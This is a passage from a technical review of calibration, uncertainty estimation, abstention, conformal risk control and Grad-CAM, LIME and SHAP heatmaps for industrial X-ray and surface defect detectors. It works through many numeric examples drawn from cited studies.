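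Overconfident networks usually need a $T$ above 1, as *On Temperature Scaling and Conformal Prediction of Deep Classifiers* (2024) notes, and this pulls the scores towards 0.5. If every box in the table had the mean score of its row, the best $T$ would be about 1.5. A score of 0.95 corresponds to $z$ = 2.94, and dividing by 1.5 gives 1.96, which corresponds to a score of 0.88. In the same way, 0.85 becomes 0.76 and 0.70 becomes 0.64. A score of 0.47 would rise slightly. But a score of 0.50 corresponds to $z$ = 0, which stays at 0 when divided by any $T$, so the error in the first row is unchanged and the ECE falls only to 0.08.

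Platt scaling can correct such a case because it also adds a constant, replacing $z$ with $az+b$. With $a$ = 1 and $b$ = −0.85, the mean scores in the table become 0.30, 0.50, 0.71 and 0.89, and the ECE falls to 0.01. This ECE is optimistic because it was computed on the same boxes used to set $b$, and a fair test would need new boxes.

Both methods apply one formula to every box. According to *Sample-dependent Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Improved Calibration* (2022), a small number of samples can account for much of a network's overconfidence, so a single $T$ lowers scores that needed no correction and doesn't lower the overconfident ones enough. In a dataset where most boxes are pores, the pores determine $T$, and the crack scores may remain wrong.

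*Beyond CLIP* (2026) tested several models on images of manufactured products and found that Platt scaling improved the Brier score in 13 of 15 combinations of model and application. But on images of metal pans, the scaling lowered one model's accuracy at a threshold of 0.5 from 91% to 64%, even though the model almost always scored defective images above sound ones (AUC 0.999, where 1 means perfect separation). There was no independent calibration set for the pans, and the fitted formula moved many scores to the wrong side of the threshold.

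A correction can also fail when the images change. *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?* (2026) reports on chest X-ray classifiers whose $T$ was fitted on one hospital dataset and tested on another. The ECE changed little and in no consistent direction, but the average confidence of the wrong answers rose in all four settings. The fitted $T$ was below 1, which raises the confidence of wrong answers as well as right ones. A plant that moves a detector to another X-ray machine and keeps the old $T$ takes a similar risk, although castings differ from chest X-rays.

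### When defects are rarer than in the calibration set

A calibrated score stops being calibrated when the share of defects changes, even if the images look the same. In *Interpretable Computer Vision for Defect Detection in X-ray Tomography*, Peña Corredor, Lesseur and colleagues (2026) studied CT scans of a ceramic composite for aircraft engines. They cut slices of four specimens into small patches and trained networks to label each patch as defective or sound. About 2.7% of the 51,429 raw patches contained a defect. Because networks learn poorly from such an imbalance, the group discarded most of the sound patches, leaving 1,400 defective and 2,784 sound ones, so one in three was defective. After temperature scaling, five networks had an ECE between 0.024 and 0.047 on test patches from this curated set.

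Take 100 curated patches with a score of 0.9. If the scores are calibrated, 90 of them are defective and 10 are sound. The raw stream contains about 18 times as many sound patches for each defective one. If the patches within each class look the same in both sets, the same 90 defective patches will therefore appear alongside about 180 sound ones with the same score, and the share of real defects is

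$\frac{90}{90+180} = 0.33$

A score that used to mean a 90% chance of a defect now means a one-in-three chance. By the same calculation, a score of 0.5 would mean about a 5% chance, and a patch would need to score at least 0.994 on the curated scale to have at least a 90% chance of being defective.

This calculation is only an illustration, because the group did not discard sound patches at random. It was more likely to keep those whose brightness differed more from the typical material. The sound patches in the two sets therefore look different on average, and the true figure for the study's networks could be above or below 0.33. The raw patches did not represent normal production either, because they came from specimens that a laboratory had deliberately filled with defects. If only 0.1% of patches in production were defective, a score of 0.9 would mean about a 2% chance of a defect.

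*Interpretable machine learning approach for electron antineutrino selection* (2024), a particle physics paper, notes that calibration depends on the reference dataset as well as on the model. When only the share of defects changes, the correction is to add the same constant to every raw value, here $-\ln 18$, or about −2.9. Temperature scaling cannot add a constant, but Platt scaling can, and the constant can also be calculated directly from the plant's own defect rate. Collecting the data is harder. At a defect rate of 2.7%, someone has to label about 3,700 patches to find 100 defective ones, and at 0.1%, about 100,000.

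The share of defects also affects whether a plant should act on a model's classifications. Di Francesco, Forrest and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?*, examined this with a network that sorts weld radiographs into four classes: no anomaly, cracking, porosity and lack of penetration. They estimated the uncertainty in the network's error rates after a test on 246 radiographs, rather than calibrating individual scores. For each true class, their method starts by adding one imaginary case to each of the four possible labels. The network labelled 2 of 64 cracked welds as sound, which gives an estimated miss rate of 3/68, or 4.4%. It labelled none of the 60 welds with lack of penetration as sound, but the estimate is still 1/64, or 1.6%, because a miss remains possible after 60 cases without one.

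The group then combined these rates with assumed costs, including £350 for an inspector to read one radiograph and far larger sums for a failed weld. In their hybrid strategy, an inspector checks only the welds that the network labels as cracked or lacking penetration. This costs an average of £44 for a sound weld, compared with £350 if an inspector reads every radiograph. For welds with any of the three types of defect, reading every radiograph is cheaper because the network's misses are so expensive. If the three types are equally common, the hybrid strategy is cheaper overall when more than about 84.5% of the welds are sound. The calculation assumes that inspectors never make mistakes, which favours reading every radiograph.

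### Flaws without a box

Calibrating the box scores gives no information about flaws the detector missed. In the table above, 134 of the 200 boxes lie on real defects. Assuming one box per detected defect, recall would be 89% if the test images contained 150 defects and 27% if they contained 500. The ECE would be 0.12 in both cases, and even a perfect correction of the scores would not add boxes for the missed flaws.

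A detector discards nearly all of its candidate boxes, so testers cannot sensibly count its correct decisions about empty background. *Uncertainty Calibration and its Application to Object Detection* (2023) therefore compares scores with precision, which involves only the boxes that remain. *A Theoretical and Practical Framework for Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Object Detection* (2023) criticizes two calibration measures designed for detectors because they ignore misses entirely, which can be critical where safety is at stake. A radiograph without boxes has no scores, so the operator can rely only on the measured probability of detection (POD).

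Classifiers that score every patch avoid part of this problem, because even the patches classified as sound have scores. If 10,000 patches each have a score of 0.01 and the scores are calibrated for that production line, about 100 of the patches contain a defect. A plant could therefore add up the scores of the patches classified as sound to estimate how many defects it misses. However, someone would have to examine thousands of these patches to check the estimate, and would still miss any flaw that is invisible in the image.

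### Noisy images and missing training data

A middling score can have two causes. In a radiograph taken with a short exposure, a small pore may be no darker than the random variation around it. The resulting uncertainty is called aleatoric. More training images would not remove it, but a longer exposure might. Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in the training data. A network trained on thousands of pores and a handful of cracks may respond erratically to even a sharp crack, and more images of cracks would help.

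*Trustworthy Visual Quality Inspection under Data Scarcity in Manufacturing* (2026) considers epistemic uncertainty critical in defect inspection because examples of defects are scarce. It also warns that classifiers can give wrong answers with high confidence for unfamiliar types of defect. Temperature scaling and Platt scaling cannot detect this, because both use only the classifier's raw output, which may be the same for an unfamiliar defect as for a familiar one.

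Researchers estimate epistemic uncertainty by comparing the scores that several networks, or several versions of one network, give the same image. Suppose four networks score one spot at 0.46, 0.48, 0.47 and 0.47, and another at 0.05, 0.95, 0.10 and 0.78. Both spots have a mean score of 0.47. All four networks score the first spot as ambiguous, which points to a noisy image. The scores for the second spot have a standard deviation of 0.40, which suggests that the training data did not determine how to score such a spot.

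### Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles

Dropout is a training technique that sets a random selection of the network's internal values to zero at each training step, which keeps the network from relying too heavily on any one of them. The software normally switches dropout off after training. Monte Carlo dropout, which needs only one trained network, leaves it on, so each pass of the same image gives a slightly different result. The mean of the results from many passes is the prediction, and their standard deviation is the uncertainty.

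A deep ensemble consists of several networks with the same design, each trained from different random starting weights. They all learn to fit the training images, so they tend to agree on similar images. Training does not force them to agree on unfamiliar images, so their outputs differ more on those. Box detectors need an extra step to match the boxes from different runs. A box that appears in only 3 of 20 runs is a sign of uncertainty, and might reveal a crack that a single run would have missed.

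Both methods have drawbacks. In tests on images of blood vessels, *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026) found that an ensemble of five networks took about four times as long per image as a dropout model. Dropout improved little after 20 to 30 passes, and it marked large areas as somewhat uncertain instead of pinpointing the errors. If a weld radiograph were marked this way, the operator would have to recheck much of the image.

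Researchers have applied dropout to industrial CT for some years. *We Know Where We Don't Know* (2019) compared it with a network that learns a range for each weight instead of a single value, using scans of laser-welded metal and graphite electrodes. It also cites the objection that the spread between dropout passes reflects randomness built into the model rather than uncertainty about what the model has learned.

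### A test on ultrasonic images

*Application of machine learning to ultrasonic nondestructive evaluation* (Pyle, 2023) compares the two methods in detail for ultrasonic testing, which uses sound instead of X-rays. Pyle trained networks on simulated images to estimate the depth of cracks in pipe walls. He used a small set of images from real specimens only to decide when to stop training, and ran the main test on 1,269 other sets from real specimens. The typical error of a single network rose from 0.095 mm on simulated cracks to 0.63 mm on real ones, mainly because the simulation was imperfect.

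Pyle compared a plain ensemble of 60 networks, a modified ensemble of the same size, and one dropout network that processed each set of images 200 times. The modification made the networks' internal features better reflect how much two images differ. Pyle grouped the test cases by predicted uncertainty and compared each group's uncertainty with the actual spread of its errors. With the most uncertain tenth excluded, the correlation was 0.95 for the plain ensemble, 0.98 for the modified one and 0.84 for dropout. These figures are less reliable than would be expected from 1,269 cases, because the images came from fewer than 30 manufactured defects.

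All three methods also understated the size of the errors on real specimens. A plant could use their uncertainty estimates to rank results by how doubtful they are, but it would need a correction fitted on real defects, much like temperature scaling, to convert those estimates into an expected error in millimetres.

Ensembles can understate uncertainty when their networks make similar errors. This happened with the largest defects, which were 5 mm long. The simulation relied on an assumption that did not hold for defects of this size, and the networks all made these defects too small, so their outputs stayed close together. The modified ensemble gave these defects a higher average uncertainty than 92% of the other test cases, but the values were still low compared with the actual errors. Networks trained on the same flawed radiographs or mistaken labels could also agree on a wrong answer.

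Pyle also tested 76 sets of images unlike the training data, showing drilled holes, cracks buried inside the wall, or no defect. Dropout gave them only slightly raised uncertainty. The modified ensemble did best, but even with it, a threshold that flagged the most uncertain 10% of the ordinary cases (excluding 5 mm defects) would have caught only 60% of the unfamiliar ones.

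## Checks that flag the detector's likely errors

Dropout and ensembles estimate the uncertainty of each result, but a plant still needs a rule for acting on high uncertainty, such as sending the radiograph to an operator. Some self-checks flag unfamiliar or doubtful images, and another compares heatmaps to find defects the network missed. Conformal risk control uses labelled flaws to set the score threshold so that the average miss rate stays below a chosen limit. All these methods reduce misses by giving the operator more to look at, and much of the evidence for them comes from photographs and medical images, not radiographs.

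### Why a detector gives no warning of a miss

During training, the software compares every output with a label, so a missed flaw increases the training loss. Production images have no labels, so this comparison can't catch missed flaws. If the threshold is 0.4 and the best box on a small pore scores 0.31, the operator sees an image with no boxes, just as for a sound weld.

A second, lower threshold would help in this case, because the plant could send every radiograph with a box scoring between 0.2 and 0.4 to an operator. But a crack that hardly affects the network's features may score 0.01, like the sound metal around it, and then no threshold separates the two. A self-check therefore needs information beyond the final score, for example from the training images, other layers of the network, or tests on known flaws.

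### Tests for unfamiliar images

*Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) defines the general task as deciding whether each image in a mixture from two sources came from the one that supplied the training images. *Far Away in the Deep Space* (2022) notes that in industrial inspection, images of healthy items are plentiful but the distribution of possible faults is unknown. A developer can therefore build the test using familiar images, but cannot know in advance what unfamiliar ones will look like.

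One check compares each new image with the training images. The software stores the features that the network computed for the training images, computes the same features for the new image, and measures the distance to the nearest stored ones. If the distance exceeds a limit, the image goes to an operator. Suppose a plant sets the limit so that 1% of ordinary radiographs exceed it, and one radiograph in 1,000 is unlike the training images. Even if the check catches all of these, 100,000 radiographs will produce 100 justified alarms and 999 unnecessary ones.

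Epistemic uncertainty can serve the same purpose. *Trustworthy Visual Quality Inspection under Data Scarcity in Manufacturing* proposes treating a low value as a sign of a familiar image and a high value as a sign of a new type of defect. But in its tests on two types of surface defect, fingerprints and smudges, the Bayesian networks (whose weights are treated as uncertain) gave a value of 0.00 every time, so no threshold could pick out an unfamiliar image. The paper links the zeros to its small test set. An ensemble gave values above zero on the same task and ran faster.

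These tests do not address errors on familiar images. A faint pore in an ordinary weld lies well within the range of the training data, but the detector may still miss it. A test that compares whole images can also miss a narrow crack, because the crack changes only a few pixels out of millions.

### Handing doubtful images to the operator

A system can also decline to decide when its prediction seems unreliable. Researchers call this abstention or selective classification. *Morphology-Aware Ambiguity Learning for Wafer Defect Decision Support* (2026), a paper on defect patterns in silicon wafers, describes it as trading coverage for reliability, where coverage is the share of cases the system decides itself.

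Suppose a classifier makes 20 errors on 1,000 radiographs, an error rate of 2%, and an operator reviews the 100 with the most uncertain predictions. If these include 12 of the errors, 8 remain among the other 900, a rate of 0.9%. If the plant picked 100 radiographs at random instead, they would include about 2 errors, and the rate on the rest would still be 2%. The benefit depends on how well the uncertainty separates errors from correct results.

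High reliability can require referring many images to a person. *A Physics-Informed Neuro-Fuzzy Framework for Quantum Error Attribution* (2026) cites a result by Geifman and El-Yaniv on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. The network labelled 60% of the images (its coverage), and the correct label was missing from its top five for only 2% of those. A person would have had to label the other 40%.

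*Automated HER2 scoring with uncertainty quantification using lensfree holography and deep learning* (2026) describes a check on a network that grades tissue samples. The check rejected 30.4% of the misclassified samples and 7.2% of the correctly classified ones. If the network had been wrong on 10% of all samples, the check would have rejected 9.5% of them and lowered the error rate on the rest to 7.7%. It rejected every highest-grade sample that the network had classified as the lowest grade, which is among the most serious errors.

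Chow showed that the optimal system refers an image to an inspector when the expected cost of an error exceeds the cost of the referral. This threshold can be low, as the costs that Di Francesco and colleagues assumed for weld radiographs show. A weld failure costs £97,500 on average, and leaving a crack unrepaired costs half as much, or £48,750. Repairing the crack costs £1,000, so finding it saves £47,750. At £350 per reading, an inspection pays off once the probability of a crack exceeds 350/47,750, or 0.7%. A weld labelled "no anomaly" with 98% confidence should therefore go to an inspector if the remaining 2% is the probability of a crack. This calculation is reliable only if the probabilities are well calibrated.

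The hybrid strategy in the same study uses only the network's label, so no weld labelled "no anomaly" goes to an inspector. The network gave this label to 81 of the 246 test radiographs, and nine of those 81 showed defects, two with cracks and seven with porosity.

Two other studies from 2026 deal with abstention, though not on X-ray images. *Epistemic Uncertainty-Aware Defect Detection for Quality Control in Medical Device Manufacturing* (2026) used synthetic benchmarks and reports about medical devices. On the synthetic data, abstaining on a fairly small share of cases reduced the risk from wrong decisions. The wafer paper adds a step between automatic classification and full review for cases where the candidate defect types form a meaningful pair. The engineer then gets two possible defect types to consider instead of only a warning.

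### Comparing heatmaps to find missed defects

Abstaining when confidence is low doesn't prevent errors when a network is confidently wrong about a familiar image. *When Can We Trust Deep Neural Networks?* (Dong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a check for images that show defects but that a network has labelled as sound. The check uses heatmaps, which show how strongly each region of an image affected the output.

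Their network is a binary classifier that labels a whole image as "defect" or "background". For an image labelled "background", the check needs three heatmaps. Two come from Grad-CAM, a class-specific method, which produces one map for "defect" and another for "background". The third comes from FullGrad, a class-agnostic method, whose map is nearly the same for both classes and tends to highlight anything that stands out from the background. The software converts each heatmap into a black-and-white mask and computes the overlaps as intersection over union (IoU):

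$\Delta\mathrm{IoU} = \mathrm{IoU}(D, A) - \mathrm{IoU}(B, A)$

Here $D$ is the mask for "defect", $B$ the mask for "background" and $A$ the class-agnostic mask. $D$ and $A$ tend to overlap if the image contains a missed defect, but overlap little if it shows no defect.

Suppose $A$ covers 100 pixels, $D$ covers 120 and $B$ covers 600. In an image with a missed defect, $A$ might share 80 pixels with $D$, for an overlap of 80/140 or 0.57, and only 15 with $B$, for an overlap of 0.02. The score is the difference, 0.55. In a sound image, $A$ might share 10 pixels with $D$ and 60 with $B$, which gives 0.048 − 0.094, or about −0.05. The group treated any image with a score above 0.2 as suspicious.

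Some missed defects affect the heatmaps too weakly for this to work. The group therefore added what they call adversarial enhancement, which changes the image slightly in the direction that raises the network's output for "defect", $y_1$:

$x^{t} = x^{t-1} + \eta\,\frac{\partial y_1}{\partial x^{t-1}}$

They took two such steps with $\eta$ = 0.01 before computing the heatmaps. This strengthens the features of a real defect, but the software has to treat every image the same way, so harmless marks also begin to resemble defects.

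Both benchmarks consist of surface images, not X-rays. Dong and colleagues describe them as images of commutators, which are parts of electric motors. The Kolektor SDD test set has 16 defective and 105 sound images, and the SDD2 test set has 110 defective and 894 sound images. They used VGG16, an older standard network, and on SDD2 they also tested a version with an added attention module. For comparison, they flagged images by confidence alone, with a limit of 0.95. The table counts only images that the network had labelled as sound.

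| Test set and network | Check | Missed defects flagged | Sound images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDD, VGG16 | Confidence | 0 of 1 | 2 of 105 |
| SDD, VGG16 | ΔIoU | 1 of 1 | 21 of 105 |
| SDD2, VGG16 | Confidence | 2 of 19 | 13 of 887 |
| SDD2, VGG16 | ΔIoU | 10 of 19 | 64 of 887 |
| SDD2, VGG16 | ΔIoU, enhanced | 17 of 19 | 468 of 887 |
| SDD2, with attention | ΔIoU | 10 of 14 | 118 of 881 |
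| SDD2, with attention | ΔIoU, enhanced | 14 of 14 | 631 of 881 |

The first benchmark provides little evidence because it had only one missed defect. On the second, the plain check flagged 10 of the 19 defects that VGG16 had missed. If an operator recognised all 10, recall would rise from 83% (91 of 110) to 92% (101 of 110), but the operator would have to look at 74 images.

Dong and colleagues' comparison does not establish their conclusion that confidence is not an effective sign of error. On SDD2, the confidence check flagged only 15 images, two of which (about one in seven) had defects. The heatmap check flagged 74 images, with the same share of defects. A fair comparison would raise the confidence limit until the confidence check also flagged 74 images, and then count the defects among them.

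The paper's claim of 100% recall comes from the last row. To catch all 14 misses, the enhanced check flagged 645 of the 895 images labelled as sound, or 72%. The same number of images picked at random would have included about 10 of the 14. By the same calculation as for the test with 29 flaws, finding all 14 shows with 95% confidence only that the check catches at least about 81% of such misses. The group says many of the sound images flagged by mistake look similar to real defects.

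The score compares two overlaps, so it suits a choice between two classes. A network that distinguishes pores, cracks, inclusions and sound metal would produce four class-specific heatmaps, and the formula does not specify how to combine them. The group leaves this extension to future work. The check also runs only on images that the network labels as sound. If a casting has a pore and a crack, and the network reacts only to the pore, it labels the image "defect", so the check does not run and the crack is missed. On radiographs, the method could also cause false alarms, because edges and steps in wall thickness stand out from their surroundings too.

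### Setting the threshold with conformal risk control

Unlike these checks, conformal risk control limits how many misses remain, on average and under certain assumptions. It adjusts a trained detector using labelled examples that were not used in training. *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* (Andéol, Mossina and colleagues, 2025) adapts the method to detectors that mark objects with bounding boxes.

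Each labelled example has a loss $L$, a number from 0 to $B$ that measures the error. A setting $\lambda$ makes the detector more cautious as it rises, for instance by lowering the score threshold. The loss must never increase with $\lambda$ and must reach zero at the highest setting. For $n$ examples and a highest acceptable expected loss $\alpha$, the developer chooses the smallest $\lambda$ for which

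$\frac{L_1(\lambda) + \dots + L_n(\lambda) + B}{n+1} \le \alpha$

The added $B$ stands for the next, unseen case and assumes the worst possible loss for it.

Suppose a plant wants a miss rate of at most 1%. Each example is one labelled flaw, with a loss of 1 if the detector misses it and 0 otherwise, so $B$ = 1. With $k$ misses, the rule becomes

$\frac{k+1}{n+1} \le 0.01$

Even if the detector misses nothing, $n+1$ must be at least 100, so the plant needs at least 99 flaws. With 299 flaws, the rule allows two misses, because 3/300 is exactly 0.01. To find the threshold, the software records the highest score of any box on each flaw and sorts the 299 scores. If the four lowest are 0.04, 0.11, 0.19 and 0.22, the threshold is 0.19, and the detector misses the two flaws that score below it.

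The guarantee holds because, if the next flaw comes from the same source as the other 299, its score is equally likely to take any of the 300 places in the combined ranking. The detector misses the flaw only if its score is among the three lowest, which has a probability of 3/300, or 1%.

The plant has to calibrate on flaws rather than all images, because sound images would have a loss of zero and pull down the average. If only one image in 200 had a defect, a detector that missed every defect would have an average loss of 0.5%, well within the limit. The rule also requires that the loss can reach zero. If three of the 299 flaws have no box at any threshold, no threshold satisfies the rule, and the detector needs a fallback such as sending every image to an operator. The rule does not limit false calls, so for a poor detector it might set the threshold at 0.02 and produce many boxes on sound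 metal.

Some conformal methods for detectors do not account for missed objects. In *Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Detection of Railway Signals*, Andéol, Fel and colleagues (2023) added a fixed margin to each side of the predicted boxes, aiming to cover the whole signal in 90% of cases. This raised the share of boxes that did so from 10.6% to 92.1%, counting only signals that the detector had found.

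### When the guarantee applies

The ranking argument requires the calibration flaws and the new flaw to be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change the probability of the data. Independent samples from an unchanging process meet this condition. Andéol and colleagues point out in their 2025 paper that the training images can come from a different process. A plant could therefore buy a detector trained on other castings and calibrate it on castings of its own.

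Changes in production can easily break the assumption. If a new alloy or a shorter exposure lowers the scores of new flaws, they will fall below the threshold more often than the ranking predicts. Flaws from the same part, as in the test with 29 flaws, are also a problem because they are not independent. In the railway study, the researchers used video frames at least three seconds apart to limit the dependence between images. They also expect that the guarantees will need changes to suit continuous streams of data.

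A plant could use one flaw per part, but at a defect rate of 0.1% it would have to inspect about 300,000 parts to collect 299 flaws. It might have to start again when the process changes.

### An average is weaker than a 90/95 demonstration

A miss rate of 1% sounds stricter than the 90/95 demonstration, which requires a probability of detection (POD) of only 90%. But the 1% is an average over all the calibration sets that the plant might have collected, and it has only one. With 99 flaws, the threshold equals the lowest of their scores. If none of the 99 belongs to the 1% of flaws that are hardest to detect, the true miss rate at this threshold is above 1%. The probability of this is

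$0.99^{99} = 0.37$

If the detector misses two of 299 flaws, the probability that its true miss rate exceeds 1% is still 42%. For 95% confidence that the rate is at most 1%, the detector would have to find all 299 flaws, because $0.99^{299}$ is just under 0.05. Similarly, for a miss rate of 10%, the conformal rule requires nine flaws without a miss, while the 90/95 demonstration requires 29.

The conformal average, like average recall, covers flaws of all sizes, so the two permitted misses may be the only flaws close to the acceptance limit. A 90/95 demonstration applies to flaws of a stated size, but it also averages over other conditions. When one inspector in the study by Xia and colleagues first read the simulated weld images, the crack size needed for detection ranged from 15 to 40 micrometres, largely because weld bead thickness varied.

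### Rare types of defect

A low average miss rate can hide frequent misses of a rare type of defect. If only two of the 299 calibration flaws are cracks, the detector can miss both and still stay within the permitted number of misses.

Combes, Coeurjolly and Dervillé (2026) raise this objection in *Macro Mondrian Conformal Risk Control*, with industrial inspection in mind. Combes and Dervillé work at the tyre manufacturer Michelin, but the group tested its method on medical images of polyps and on street scenes. For the polyps, they set a 10% limit on the share of the polyp that the network may leave unmarked, and ran 1,000 random splits of 400 calibration images and 100 test images. The standard method left 8.3% unmarked on average, but in the worst of three size groups the average was 24.9% according to their results table, or 31.9% according to their text. It exceeded the limit for the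 two groups with the largest polyps, which together made up only 30% of the images.

Setting a separate threshold for each group lowered the worst group's loss to 9.8%, but each group then needs enough examples of its own. With nine cracks, as in the aerospace weld data, the lowest limit the rule can guarantee is 10%, and only if the detector misses none of them. On the street scenes, where some groups were small, separate thresholds made the marked areas 51 times as large as the true ones on average, compared with 2.9 times for the standard method. *Uncertainty-aware Feedback Loop Diagnosis* (2026) also sets thresholds per class, for defect patterns on wafers. Labels that do not pass their threshold remain undecided, and the system scans more of the wafer.

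Combes and colleagues propose a compromise with a single threshold. They choose a weight for each group and multiply each image's loss by that weight divided by the group's frequency. The very large polyps made up 5% of the images and had a weight of 0.65, so their losses were multiplied by 13. This lowered the average loss to 3.3% and the worst group's loss to 11.7%. The worst group was still above the limit because the method controls only the weighted average. The method also requires more data because the largest possible loss $B$ rises from 1 to about 13, so a limit of 1% would require at least 1,299 examples instead of 99.

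### A test on steel surfaces

*Conformal Segmentation in Industrial Surface Defect Detection with Statistical Guarantees* (Shen and Liu, 2025) applied conformal risk control to photographs of steel surfaces. Shen and Liu used a segmentation network, Mask R-CNN, on two public datasets, with 25,894 images from the steel company Severstal and 1,800 from the NEU benchmark. Before correction, the version with a ResNet-50 base found 25% of the defective pixels in the Severstal dataset and 45% in NEU.

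One experiment on the Severstal images set a 70% limit on the share of marked pixels that are false, and the actual share was 67.7%. That is within the limit, but an operator could do little with marks that are two-thirds wrong. The guarantee is also doubtful here, because the share of false pixels can rise or fall as the threshold gets stricter. Suppose a network marks ten pixels, two of them false, and a stricter threshold leaves four pixels, including the same two. The share of false pixels then rises from 20% to 50%.

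Mossina and Friedrich (2025), in *Controlling False Positives in Image Segmentation via Conformal Prediction*, avoid this by always dividing by the area the network originally marked, so the share in the example stays at 20%. They tested the method on polyp images, aiming to keep false pixels to at most 1% of that area in 90% of images. The percentage of images that met the limit rose from 16.5% to 92.6%, but the stricter threshold removed almost half of the marked area, including many correct pixels.

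Shen and Liu also limited the share of defective pixels that the network misses, which is closer to what an inspector needs. For limits of 10%, 20% and 30% on the NEU images, they report actual rates of 8–9%, 14–19% and 27–28%. However, these figures conflict with the rest of the paper. The network marks every pixel that scores at least $1-\lambda$, so a higher $\lambda$ means fewer misses. The chosen $\lambda$ should therefore fall as the limit becomes looser, but it rises from 0.5 to 0.9. They also report that the miss rate on NEU falls only from 43.6% to 30.5% as $\lambda$ rises from 0.1 to 0.9, so the rate at 0.5 should be above 30%, not 8–9%. If both sets of figures describe the same network, at least one set is wrong.

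## Heatmaps as explanations of a detection

Dong and colleagues used heatmaps to find defects that a network had missed. More often, developers show heatmaps to operators to explain a result. Bright colours mark the regions that raised the score. A heatmap can show roughly which regions influenced the output, but not which features in those regions the network used. A map that highlights the defect looks convincing to an expert, even if the output depended on something else. Researchers therefore test heatmaps by removing the marked regions and measuring how far the score falls, although the result depends heavily on how they remove them.

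### Why nobody can read the features directly

*WeldVGG* (2025), a study of weld radiographs in the journal *Sensors*, describes a typical network. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, its last convolutional layer produces a feature grid of 28 by 28 cells, with 512 numbers in each cell. The values from one filter across the grid form a channel, so this layer has 512 channels.

Nothing in the training makes one channel stand for pores and another for cracks. Suppose a network has two channels, with values (4, 0) for a pore and (0, 4) for a crack. Its pore score could then be the value of channel 1. A second network might compute the sum of these two values in channel 1, and the first value plus twice the second in channel 2. A pore would then give (4, 4) and a crack (4, 8). If this network calculates the pore score as twice channel 1 minus channel 2, it gets 4 for the pore and 0 for the crack,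 the same as the first network. But its channel 1 has the same value for both flaws, and its channel 2 responds to both. Since the scores are the same, training doesn't favor the network whose channels are easier to interpret. With 512 channels, the mixtures can be far more complicated.

### Grad-CAM step by step

Gradient-weighted class activation mapping (Grad-CAM) measures how much each channel affects a chosen score, then shows where the influential channels are active. It does this without identifying what each channel represents.

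The software first runs the image through the network and stores the channel values $A^k_{ij}$, where $k$ is the channel and $i,j$ the cell. It then picks an output, such as the raw value $z$ for "pore", and computes the gradient $\partial z/\partial A^k_{ij}$ for every value. The gradient is the rate at which $z$ rises when that one value increases. Training uses the same calculation to adjust the weights, so it takes little extra time. The average gradient over all $n$ cells gives the weight of the channel:

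$w_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial z}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$

In each cell, the software multiplies every channel value by its weight, adds up the results, and replaces negative sums with zero:

$H_{ij} = \max\left(0, \sum_k w_k A^k_{ij}\right)$

Finally, it enlarges the grid $H$ to the size of the image and colours it.

Take a grid of 2 by 2 cells and two channels:

$A^1 = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 2 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \quad A^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 2 \\ 3 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$

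Suppose the gradients of the pore score are 0.6, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 for the four cells of channel 1, reading row by row, and −0.1, −0.3, −0.2 and −0.2 for channel 2. The weights are then 0.4 and −0.2. The top left cell gets 0.4 × 4 − 0.2 × 0 = 1.6, and the top right cell gets 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4. The lower cells get −0.6 and −0.2, which become zero. The heatmap is

$H = \begin{pmatrix} 1.6 & 0.4 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$

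and the operator sees a bright spot at the top left with a fainter one beside it. The map does not show that the lower left cell lowered the pore score.

Averaging the gradients also loses information. The variant HiResCAM instead multiplies each value by its own gradient. In the example, this gives 2.4 at the top left and 0.2 at the top right, so the fainter spot almost disappears, even though the network and the image are the same. Grad-CAM++, the variant used in *WeldVGG*, computes the channel weights from higher-order gradients and works better on images that contain several objects of the same type, such as a group of pores.

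### LIME and SHAP

Other methods ignore the inside of the network. They change the image and record what happens to the score. The simplest is occlusion, which covers one region at a time. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) divides the image into regions, hides many random combinations of them, and fits a simple model $g$ to the network's scores $f$. For a set of altered images $m$, it minimises

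$\sum_m \pi(m)\,(f(m)-g(m))^2$

where $\pi(m)$ is larger for images that differ less from the original. If $g$ is a weighted sum over the visible regions, the weight of each region is its importance. SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) takes its rule from game theory. It reveals the regions one after another, records how much each raises the score, and averages over every possible order.

Suppose a radiograph contains a dark spot next to the edge of a lead letter. The pore score is 0.1 with both hidden, 0.5 with only the spot visible, 0.3 with only the letter's edge visible, and 0.9 with both visible. For LIME, assume that $\pi$ halves with each hidden region.

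| Method | Dark spot | Letter's edge |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| LIME | 0.53 | 0.33 |
| SHAP | 0.50 | 0.30 |

The SHAP values add up to 0.8, the full rise from 0.1 to 0.9. The occlusion values add up to 1.0, because each includes the extra effect of the two regions appearing together. None of the three is wrong, since each measures something slightly different, but an operator who sees only coloured regions cannot tell which measure the software used.

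These methods work with any network but need many passes through it. Fifty regions can be hidden in about $10^{15}$ combinations, so SHAP programs have to estimate the average from a sample. In *Interpretability of Deep Learning Models for Visual Defect Detection*, Elion, Tabti and Budynek timed the simpler methods on photographs of castings. A normal pass took 51 milliseconds, Grad-CAM 89 and occlusion 160. They also point out that altered images can fall outside the range of the training data. On a radiograph, a black or grey patch over a region can look like a flaw or a thicker wall, and the score then reflects the patch as well as the missing region.

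### Heatmaps judged by certified inspectors

Basha and Nambiar (2025), in *Advancing Welding Defect Detection in Maritime Operations via Adapt-WeldNet*, asked inspection personnel to judge the heatmaps of a weld classifier. They used RIAWELC, a public collection of 24,407 weld radiographs labelled as crack, porosity, lack of penetration or no defect. Their software tested combinations of eight network designs, seven training algorithms and other settings, and selected DenseNet121 as the network. Basha and Nambiar then used Grad-CAM and LIME to produce explanations.

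The judges were auditors with a Level II certificate from the American Society for Nondestructive Testing, which qualifies a person to inspect and interpret the results. For each film, they recorded whether it was clear, noisy, overexposed or underexposed, and whether the defect was a crack, lack of penetration or porosity. For each of the two explanations, they recorded whether it had detected the defect and whether the defect was clearly, partly or not visible, and rated their confidence in the explanation from 1 to 5. About 37% of the films were of good quality, 26% underexposed, 22% overexposed and 15% noisy.

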